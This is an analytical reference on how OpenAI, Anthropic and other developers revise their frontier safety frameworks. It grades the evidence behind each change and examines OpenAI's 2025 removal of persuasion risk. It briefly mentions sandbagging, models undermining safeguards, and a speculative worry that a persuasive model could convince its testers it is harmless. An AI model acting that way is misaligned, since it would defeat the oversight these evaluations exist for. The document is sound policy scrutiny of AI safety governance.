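The new text supports him. OpenAI now aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. It will test with the most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). But it will tailor these measures to the access it expects attackers to have, giving the example of fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can fine-tune it. A promise that used to apply generally now seems to depend on how OpenAI plans to release the model.

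The closest item in OpenAI's list is the sixth, where the company promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and says it will consider a range of techniques. A reader would take this for an addition, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI had made one of the techniques conditional.

In OpenAI's defence, it called its list "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete. The framework also allows for a separate variant of the model that hardly ever refuses, and making one may itself require some fine-tuning. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model after release, and this makes its earlier reports out of date, the framework requires a new assessment. It is also reasonable to ask why a company should test for something that no customer can do.

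One answer is that someone could steal the weights and fine-tune them, regardless of how OpenAI had planned to release the model. The revision therefore belongs under "route to harm" in the threat model, because the new text makes much more sense if OpenAI can keep its weights secure. A reader who saw only the sixth item wouldn't know that the testing now rests on this assumption, so Adler was right that the change belonged on the list.

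Anthropic later made a comparable cut. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, test models without their safety mechanisms and carry out at least basic fine-tuning. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish its evaluations and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but it dropped the detailed requirements. Anthropic may well test the same way as before, but the policy no longer requires it to, and the log entry for version 3.0 omits this change.

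### Changes made between versions

Comparing versions of a framework won't reveal changes the developer made elsewhere. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the sample tasks its first policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It had not issued a new version of the policy, and it acknowledged that the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring one.

Whether the threshold had changed depends on how one reads the old text. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that the threshold was a success rate above 50 percent on a whole class of tasks, and that the listed tasks were only examples. On this reading, Anthropic had changed the test but not the threshold. The same reader quoted a later Anthropic evaluation report that used five tasks and counted each as a success if the model managed it once in ten attempts.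 These details affect how easily a model reaches a threshold, so evaluation reports and system cards are worth saving along with the frameworks.

Anthropic has a better system for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified", with the old wording, the date of that wording and the outcome. One goal, set in February 2026 and focused on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters. Because the archive keeps the old wording, a reader can ask whether the comparison also covered chemical weapons. A similar archive for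 capability thresholds would remove much of the work described above.

### Outside trackers

Few people have time to compare every version of every framework, so it makes sense to use the work of those who do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, also monitors companies' websites for unannounced edits. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its site the voluntary safety commitments it made to the Biden White House in 2023. Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn the commitments, since version 2.2 of its policy, published two months later, still cited them and said that the policy helped to satisfy them. When a tracker finds that a company has deleted a commitment from a page, readers therefore need to check the company's other documents to find out whether it has dropped the commitment.

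Automated services cover more documents, but with less judgement. ConductAtlas, for example, alerts subscribers when a company's terms change. Its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* flagged that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons, from a model that could help expert-backed teams to one that could stand in for world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic called this a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in its own log that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. The entry is filed under a system card, so Anthropic may have described the same change differently in two documents. ConductAtlas rated its own confidence as medium, and its entries are best used to find the original text.

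Commentators who read a framework line by line often explain why a change matters, which software can't do, but they can also misread the text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic plans to match competitors with strong safety measures, but won't let a failure to do so delay its models. This appears to merge two separate commitments. If all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their most capable models are safe, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it matches them. It reserves the right not to delay only when a single competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. The first promise is hedged, because Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, but it is much firmer than thezvi's summary suggests.

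## Grading the reason given for a change

The evidence grade is this reference's own scale for how much of a developer's explanation for a change other people can check. It rates the explanation, not the change, so a revision that makes everyone safer can still get a low grade.

| Grade | What the developer has published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No record of the change | OpenAI's 2025 exemption for models derived from weaker ones |
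| 1 | A record without a reason | New powers for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in version 3.2 |
| 2 | A reason with nothing to check it against | Anthropic's longer evaluation interval in version 2.0 |
| 3 | An argument an outsider can test | Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 |
| 4 | Specific evidence an outsider can inspect | None in Anthropic's log |

The example for grade 0 comes from a footnote in OpenAI's second framework. Under that footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, its smaller, compressed or further-trained versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fully developers report their revisions, found no mention of this among the twelve changes OpenAI listed.

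Grades 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart. Anthropic said it lengthened its evaluation interval because the old one rushed its teams. Only Anthropic knows how its teams worked, so that reason gets a 2. Its argument about insiders gets a 3 because outsiders can investigate the claim it depends on, that attackers are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft.

A few rules settle most doubtful cases. Stating only a purpose, such as a wish for flexibility, gets a 2, because it doesn't show that the old rule was in the way. Calling a change a clarification without saying what was unclear gets a 1. If a note covers several changes, the best-explained one sets the grade, which favours the developer. Documents the note links to for its reasons also count.

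### Four kinds of reason

Developers give roughly four kinds of reason for their revisions, and each calls for different evidence.

A developer may change its threat model because it has new evidence about the danger. Suppose it drops novices from a biological threshold because they fail at the laboratory work even with a model's help. A trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it would support this reason, and a later trial in which novices with the model succeeded would refute it. The evidence has to be about the threat, though. Low test scores for current models suggest that those models haven't reached the threshold, but they don't justify moving it.

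A reason based on experience of running the policy is harder to check, because the records are internal. Data on missed deadlines and staff hours would help, as would comparisons of old and new test rounds. Outsiders can sometimes check a prediction that the reason implies. For example, if a company gives itself more time to test more thoroughly, its next published evaluations should be more thorough.

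A claim that a change only clarifies the wording is the easiest to check, since both texts are public. A reader can apply the old and new rules to a hypothetical borderline model, and if the results differ, the substance has changed. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 mostly clarifications. Zhu traced 61 commitments through that revision and judged that 56 had kept their substance, four had become weaker and one was new. Zhu counts any change in scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence as material, so some of the four may be minor. Still, Zhu found no existing commitment that had become stronger, which is a little surprising if Anthropic was only clarifying the text.

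The last kind of reason is competition or cost. A developer that says a rule is too expensive while rivals ignore it should be able to point to what those rivals have released and with which safeguards. It should also say when it would bring the rule back. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite rests largely on this kind of reason.

The burden of complying with laws belongs here too. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. According to Zhu, Microsoft describes this in its log as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". Anyone can look up those obligations, so the reason gets a 3, but it is weak because the EU code and California's law set a yearly minimum, which a company that held the discussion twice a year would have met. Microsoft may have found a single yearly review simpler to run,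 but that would be a different reason.

### Anthropic's log from version 2.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's log has eight entries for these versions. Some cover a single change and one covers eleven, so the table gives each listed change its own row. The table leaves out corrections to style, terminology and typos.

| Version | Change | Reason given | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "ASL" refers to safeguards, no longer also to models | More targeted safeguards | 2 |
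| 2.0 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Anthropic no longer thinks the original level calls for ASL-3 | 2 |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Rapid progress could outpace risk assessment | 3 |
| 2.0 | A reasoned case replaces fixed tests | Fixed tests can miss risks, be too strict or go out of date | 3 |
| 2.0 | Six months between evaluations, up from three | The shorter interval rushed teams | 2 |
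| 2.0 | No sixfold buffer, and fewer rules on test methods | Methods go out of date, and nobody can predict the right buffer | 3 |
| 2.0 | Safeguards defined by their outcome | Flexibility as understanding improves | 2 |
| 2.0 | New account of which attackers and attacks security must stop | ASL-2 models aren't dangerous enough for distillation to matter | 3 |
| 2.0 | Different safeguards for trusted users | None | 1 |
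| 2.0 | New reports on capabilities and safeguards | A fuller picture for decision-makers | 2 |
| 2.0 | More internal and external checks | None | 1 |
| 2.1 | New weapons threshold for state programmes | None | 1 |
| 2.1 | AI research threshold split in two | None | 1 |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | 3 |
| 2.2 | Exclusion of sophisticated insiders | Jailbreaks are a likelier route than theft | 3 |
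| 3.0 | Complete rewrite | One company can't control the industry's risk (linked post) | 3 |
| 3.1 | New wording for the automated research threshold | Closer to the original intent | 2 |
| 3.1 | Use of internal feedback on Risk Reports | Only the label "clarificatory" | 1 |
| 3.1 | Freedom to pause when the policy doesn't require it | Only the label "clarificatory" | 1 |
| 3.2 | Trust may request external reviews | None | 1 |
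| 3.2 | Trust approves the choice of reviewers | None | 1 |
| 3.2 | Regular briefings for the Trust | None | 1 |
| 3.3 | New threshold for novel weapons | A better match with the threat model | 2 |
| 3.3 | New approach to updates between Risk Reports | None | 1 |
| 3.4 | Automated research threshold revised again | Steady or slowing progress isn't runaway progress | 3 |
| 3.4 | Unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 staff, no longer all regular-clearance staff | Sensitive material in a growing company | 3 |
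| 3.4 | Risk Reports may stop up to 30 days before publication | Easier to be thorough | 2 |
| 3.4 | Duty to disclose that a report has redactions | None | 1 |
| 3.4 | Several reviewers may divide a report | None | 1 |

Of the 29 changes, 12 get a 1, eight get a 2, nine get a 3 and none gets a 4. No change in a log can get a 0, since that grade is for changes the developer left out. Another reader might grade several of these one point higher or lower. For example, the reason for showing unredacted reports to fewer staff rests partly on the company's growth, which is public, and partly on the sensitivity of material that outsiders can't see, so a 2 would be defensible. But nothing in the log is close to a 4. Anthropic writes that its previous Risk Report already meets the new standard on disclosing redactions, and anyone can check this in the report, but this shows only that the rule is workable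 and doesn't explain why Anthropic adopted it.

Anthropic explains its changes best when it loosens a requirement. Six of the nine changes at grade 3 clearly do so, while at least six of the twelve at grade 1 add a duty, a threshold or an oversight power. It makes sense to put more effort into explaining weaker rules, because readers are more likely to object to them than to stronger ones.

The grades would also be a little higher if they covered Anthropic's website. In a note there about version 3.1, Anthropic explained that readers could take its phrase about doubling the rate of progress to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anyone can see the ambiguity by rereading the old phrase, so the reason would get a 3 instead of a 2.

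### The revisions of October 2024

Version 2.0 was Anthropic's first revision, and three of its changes are worth working through because they relaxed central parts of the original policy.

Anthropic's original policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic evaluates the model further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 safeguards are no longer automatically required. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it now believed these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

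That is candid and could well be right. A model that can copy itself to a rented server is not much of a threat if it can't pay the rent or avoid detection. But Anthropic didn't say why it had changed its mind, so the note gets a 2. Naming the step at which such a model would fail could have earned it a 3, because others could then have disputed the claim. A 4 would have required publishing tests in which models tried that step and failed. Anthropic did argue for the AI research threshold it added in the same revision, but that argument doesn't count against the old threshold.

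The second change doubled the evaluation interval. Anthropic kept its rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute also triggers a full assessment, so the longer interval mainly affects improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning.

Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late and said the delay had let teams draw out the model's abilities better. This supports its claim that the old schedule rushed them, but if three days made a real difference, an extension of a few weeks might have been enough. The grade would have been 3 instead of 2 if Anthropic had described how long a full round takes and what teams had left out to meet the deadline. A 4 would have required scores for the same model from a rushed round and a longer one.

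Anthropic also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best. It named best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a test can underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low and noted the gaps in an internal report.

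Anthropic did not say that the schedule caused these gaps, so they may not be further evidence that it was too tight. Inexperience or poor record-keeping seems at least as likely a cause, because asking a model to reason step by step takes little extra work, and a longer interval would fix neither. Anthropic did say that it had begun to track such gaps systematically, which is a more direct remedy. It could have shown how much the gaps mattered by rerunning the tests with both techniques and publishing the difference.

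Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet predict the right size. This reason gets a 3. Outside researchers can test it by using small models to predict the scores of larger ones. If their predictions were reliable, the reason would fail. Anthropic could have earned a 4 by publishing its own predictions for past models alongside the actual results.

Even with such data, the argument would have a weakness. If nobody knows how large a safety margin should be, the cautious response is to choose a generous one. Anthropic instead replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. It thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly, and acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

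At least one important change in version 2.0 gets a 0. In the first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. Under version 2.0, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", for example through simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no account of this change in anything Anthropic published about the revision.

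The new text may not have been much weaker, since interim measures had to be as good as the measures they stood in for, and version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause the training of some models. But Anthropic introduced its log entry by saying that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which gave readers no indication that the commitment to pause had changed.

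### Published ratings of safety frameworks

None of the main ratings published in 2025 and 2026 scores the reasons a developer gives for a change. Some come close.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100 percent. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

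Several criteria cover transparency. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent on public disclosure of risks, and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent. Another criterion covers whether a company explains why it leaves a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored above 10 percent on it. A developer could gain points there for explaining in its framework why it deleted a risk category, but it would gain none for explaining why it moved a threshold.

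Outside the scoring, Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clear justification, and contrasted this with Anthropic's extensive public reasoning for version 3.0. Scores fell where the text became weaker. Since the criteria measure which commitments are present, a company that explained a weakening well would apparently lose as many points as one that didn't explain it.

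The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Four of the indicators, based on SaferAI's, cover safety frameworks, but none of these concerns the reasons for revisions. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

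The experts did, however, criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, and one comment called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was mainly about this criticism. It is impossible to tell how far the criticism affected the grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both in this edition and in the one before its February rewrite. In that earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already complained that companies lacked transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds.

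Of these studies, only Zhu's is built around revisions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, traced 710 commitments through them and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the changes. The eight pairs with such an account (xAI published none for its four) contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of these, a reader of the account would not have learned what changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the account didn't mention even the general type of commitment, and roughly this share would get a 0 on the evidence grade.

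Developers seem to mention changes that weaken a commitment about as often as changes that strengthen one, but to describe the weakening changes more vaguely. If vague mentions don't count as reports, 70 percent of weakening changes and 52 percent of strengthening changes went unreported. Counting vague mentions lowers those figures to 33 and 30 percent.

These numbers need some caution because Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases alone, and the independent checks were done by Anthropic's Claude models on documents that included Anthropic's own. The models' coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but only moderately on whether a developer had announced them. Different coders would probably get percentages that differ by several points.

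Zhu measured whether developers identify their changes and deliberately did not assess the quality of their reasons. California's law requires a justification but no list of changes, so a company could explain its new approach thoughtfully without mentioning half of what it had deleted. Zhu therefore proposes also requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. The evidence grade depends on such a list too, because nobody can grade the reason for a change they haven't found.

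### Where the scale misleads

A developer can write a well-supported note for a bad change. It might, for example, raise its biological threshold and publish complete data from a trial in which novices with its model did no better than novices without it. The note would get a 4. But if the participants used the public chatbot with its filters on, the trial doesn't show what novices could do with a jailbroken or stolen copy, and the new threshold may be dangerously high. The published data would at least let someone notice the mistake.

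Sound changes can also get poor grades. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. This is an obvious improvement, because a company that picks its own reviewers will be tempted to pick lenient ones. But Anthropic gave no reason for the change, so it gets a 1. A missing reason does little harm when a rule becomes stricter, but a 1 for loosening a threshold would be a serious criticism. The grade should therefore always appear beside whether the change made the rule stricter or looser.

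A company might learn that a threshold is wrong from experiments whose details would help someone build a weapon. It shouldn't publish those details to get a better grade, but it could show them to an independent expert who is free to disagree in public. The expert's published verdict on specific evidence would justify a 4. Anthropic already has external reviewers who read the unredacted text of its Risk Reports and publish their findings, including any disagreement with the company, without revealing confidential details. Anthropic could give the same reviewers the evidence behind a changed threshold.

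## OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework, the beta version of December 2023, had four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, the only one of the four it removed entirely. By then OpenAI had published persuasion tests for several models, so outsiders can compare the decision with what the company knew at the time.

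### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI defined the category as the risk that models would convince people to change their beliefs or to act on them. It included the category mainly because a model that could match strongly persuasive human content could produce almost unlimited amounts of it for next to nothing. Such content, like a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes people a lot of work. OpenAI therefore defined the risk levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could produce cheaply.

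| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effects, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, scams and targeted phishing |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
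| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Because the beta ruled out releasing any model still rated above Medium after safeguards, a persuasion score could have stopped a launch.

However, OpenAI defined the High level poorly. It did not explain what a country-wide change agent was, and its rationale for the level mostly repeated the phrase. It presumably meant someone like the leader of a mass movement, but it is hard to see how a laboratory test could show that a model had reached that level.

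The category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). OpenAI described its four categories as an attempt to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so in 2023 it thought persuasion might cause a catastrophe without triggering any of the other three.

### What OpenAI's tests found

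OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the most careful published test of persuasion. It compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o, a model that could converse in text and speech, against articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This result put the model's text marginally over the threshold for Medium risk, which OpenAI had registered in advance. GPT-4o was rated Low in the other three categories, so persuasion alone made its overall rating Medium.

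OpenAI tested the voice version of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. Its audio clips shifted their opinions 78 percent as much as clips by humans did, and live conversations with it shifted them 65 percent as much as conversations with another person did. A week later, the effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8 percent for the conversations and -0.72 percent for the clips. OpenAI rated the voice version Low for persuasion.

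For later models, OpenAI relied on cheaper tests. The main one used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* explains that human evaluators read a post with a reply from either a person or a model, then scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these scores to calculate how often a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one. The result was about 80 to 90 percent for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, compared with 38 percent for the model behind ChatGPT in 2022.

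OpenAI also set models against each other in two games. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told it just received $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without making it suspicious.

| Model | Persuasion rating | ChangeMyView percentile | MakeMePay: share of games with a payment | MakeMeSay: share of games won |
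|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium (text), Low (voice) | 80th–90th | | |
| o1 | Medium | 80th–90th | | |
| o3-mini, before safety training | Medium | 80th–90th | 79% | 73% |
| Deep research, without browsing | Medium | 80th–90th | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Not reported | 57% | 72% |

These numbers are less informative than they look. The Reddit evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their minds. Both games measure a model's ability to influence GPT-4o and involve no human targets. The ranking also depends on the measure used. Before its safety training, o3-mini got paid in 79 percent of games but extracted only 9 percent of the available money, whereas deep research, OpenAI's web research agent, got paid half as often and took 21 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reports that GPT-4.5 succeeded by asking for only two or three dollars.

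The results also fit the framework's levels badly. A model at the Medium level was supposed to be about as persuasive as typical human content. Models that beat most human replies on Reddit had arguably exceeded that standard, but the results did not show how far they were from High. OpenAI kept them at Medium because they were not clearly superhuman, which it defined as above the 95th percentile. In the beta framework, though, "superhuman" described the Critical level, which was meant to be well above High.

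By February 2025, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged part of the problem. It wrote in its *Deep research system card*, and again in the card for GPT-4.5, that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion because real-world risks also depend on how someone personalises content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time. The influence operations it had caught often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and none of its tests measured either.

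OpenAI also argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive and wordy. This argument was sensible, but it will stop applying as models get cheaper. The company first seemed to connect its persuasion work with its decision not to offer deep research to outside developers. According to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, it then corrected the wording and said the two were separate.

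Readers of the February cards could reasonably have expected better persuasion tests. Two months later, OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework.

### The criteria of April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI introduced five criteria for its Tracked Categories. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets all five.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Probably |
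| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful in April 2025 |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in extreme cases |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Only in extreme cases |

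Persuasion probably passes the first test, because OpenAI described paths to serious harm in 2023. A model that could talk officials into handing over secrets, or help a demagogue start a war, could do enough damage. These paths have more steps than the one from a pathogen to a pandemic, but the test only requires an identifiable path.

Persuasion probably also meets OpenAI's novelty criterion. Although propaganda is old, OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or for that cost. Holding personal conversations with millions of voters at almost no expense would qualify.

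Measurability is much more doubtful, for the reasons OpenAI gave in February. A good score on a Reddit exercise is weak evidence that a model could swing an election, let alone cause thousands of deaths.

Whether persuasion can cause severe harm depends on the kind of persuasion. A swung election is not a severe harm under OpenAI's definition unless it leads to mass death or enormous economic damage, and most scams and propaganda campaigns fall far short. A model at the beta's Critical level, able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interest, would very likely meet the definition. The definition was also not much stricter than the one in a footnote to the beta, which defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. If persuasion was potentially catastrophic in 2023, a small change in wording does not explain why it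 no longer was in 2025.

OpenAI's best argument rests on the last criterion, because many of the harms from persuasion are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Persuasion usually works slowly, and other people can respond by exposing a campaign, arguing back or banning the accounts behind it. But an election result can be impossible to reverse for years, and someone who has been thoroughly persuaded may not want to reconsider.

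Ordinary political persuasion fails at least one criterion and perhaps three, while extreme persuasion could meet every criterion except measurability. The framework requires only one qualifying risk within a capability area, so to exclude persuasion, OpenAI needed to show that the extreme kind was either implausible or not yet measurable.

If persuasion was too hard to measure, OpenAI could have moved it to the framework's Research Categories, which exist partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories, review the latest findings periodically and share summaries where feasible. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. To qualify,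 a capability only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. By leaving persuasion off this list as well, OpenAI implied that it lacked even that potential, which is a far stronger claim than that it failed one of five criteria.

OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category under other names. It now mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, and deception under the undermining of safeguards. Both cover a model acting on its own, not a person using a model to manipulate other people.

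### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI recorded the removal in its change log and explained it in a short note in the main text. It wrote that many AI persuasion challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", that the framework covers only risks meeting a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The reference to severe harm suggests that persuasion failed on severity, but OpenAI did not say which criterion it failed or why.

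The explanation gets a 2 on the evidence grade because it doesn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. If someone showed that the harm from persuasion could be severe, OpenAI could reply that it had meant one of the other four criteria. One could argue for a 3, since the criteria are public and outsiders can test persuasion against them. OpenAI's note on nuclear weapons, in the same box, gets a 3 because it makes specific claims about classified information and fissile material that others can dispute.

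OpenAI may well have a better explanation internally. The beta required any team that wanted to change the framework to submit a case to the Safety Advisory Group, with a summary of the evidence for the change "(and evidence against)". If OpenAI followed this rule, someone wrote down the evidence for keeping persuasion. OpenAI could have scored a 3 or a 4 by publishing that document with anything sensitive removed. Version 2 no longer requires a summary of evidence on either side.

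OpenAI now relies on other measures instead of a threshold. Its announcement listed the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. The framework added OpenAI's work on C2PA, an industry standard for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

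OpenAI's usage rules and labels on AI-generated images and videos may do more against everyday propaganda than its persuasion threshold would have, since that threshold was set at the level of a country-wide change agent. But the threshold required OpenAI to test a model before release and hold it back if it was too persuasive. Usage rules apply after release, depend on investigators finding the people who break them, and do little about a stolen model. Labels don't help much against a chatbot that everyone already knows is a chatbot.

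### The argument over the removal

Critics objected soon after the announcement. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that including persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework, and that other developers' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that OpenAI and society could deal with Medium-level persuasion in other ways, but saw no societal response that could cope with the Critical level. The only technical ground he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought harm from persuasion could easily become irremediable, because the people who would have to stop it might be persuaded not to. He also thought a sufficiently persuasive model might convince its testers that it was harmless.

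That last possibility is speculative, and OpenAI's results gave no sign that its models were close to it. But a preparedness framework is supposed to cover dangers before they arrive, so thezvi seems right that low current scores are a weak reason to stop measuring. He gives too little attention to severity, though, which is the only criterion OpenAI hints at in its note.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, argued that persuasion can be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Most of those harms would fall below OpenAI's severity threshold, so her argument is in effect an objection to the threshold. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe mostly described the change rather than criticizing it. He thought OpenAI might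 now leave persuasion to society and regulators, or handle it through its own usage rules, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions, but he was referring to the clause on rivals' releases, not persuasion.

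The public record only modestly supports the suspicion about motives. OpenAI's models had already reached Medium in persuasion, among other categories, and a High rating would have blocked a release. But ChangeMyView scores had barely changed since GPT-4o, and no published result suggested that the next model would reach High. Version 2 also abolished the Low and Medium levels, so OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a Tracked Category without delaying any model it had at the time. Removing it would have spared OpenAI some testing and, more importantly, a possible obstacle in later years.

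Some people who follow these frameworks closely supported the change. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is quite critical of the company, wrote in a footnote that the removal "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less about changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He added that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a weapons attack or a cyberattack.

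Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the removal of persuasion in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, saying that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

The best case for the removal is that OpenAI had a threshold it could not define, tests that did not measure what it cared about, and no obvious safeguard to apply if a model crossed the threshold. A company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but refusal is harder to apply to persuasion, which is part of teaching, advertising, public health and ordinary conversation. Keeping such a category can give a false impression of safety and take up staff time that would be better spent on biology or cybersecurity.

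Vague thresholds and weak tests are good reasons not to keep persuasion as a Tracked Category in its 2023 form, but they are weak reasons not to make it a Research Category, since those categories are meant to fix such problems. OpenAI should have made persuasion a Research Category in April 2025 or explained why it didn't warrant one.

### Trials before and after the decision

OpenAI could also draw on outside evidence. In September 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a trial in *Science* in which 2,190 Americans each talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Although most people would welcome this use, the trial showed that a short conversation with an AI could durably weaken beliefs that many psychologists had thought very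 hard to change. In OpenAI's own voice trial, by contrast, the effect had almost vanished within a week.

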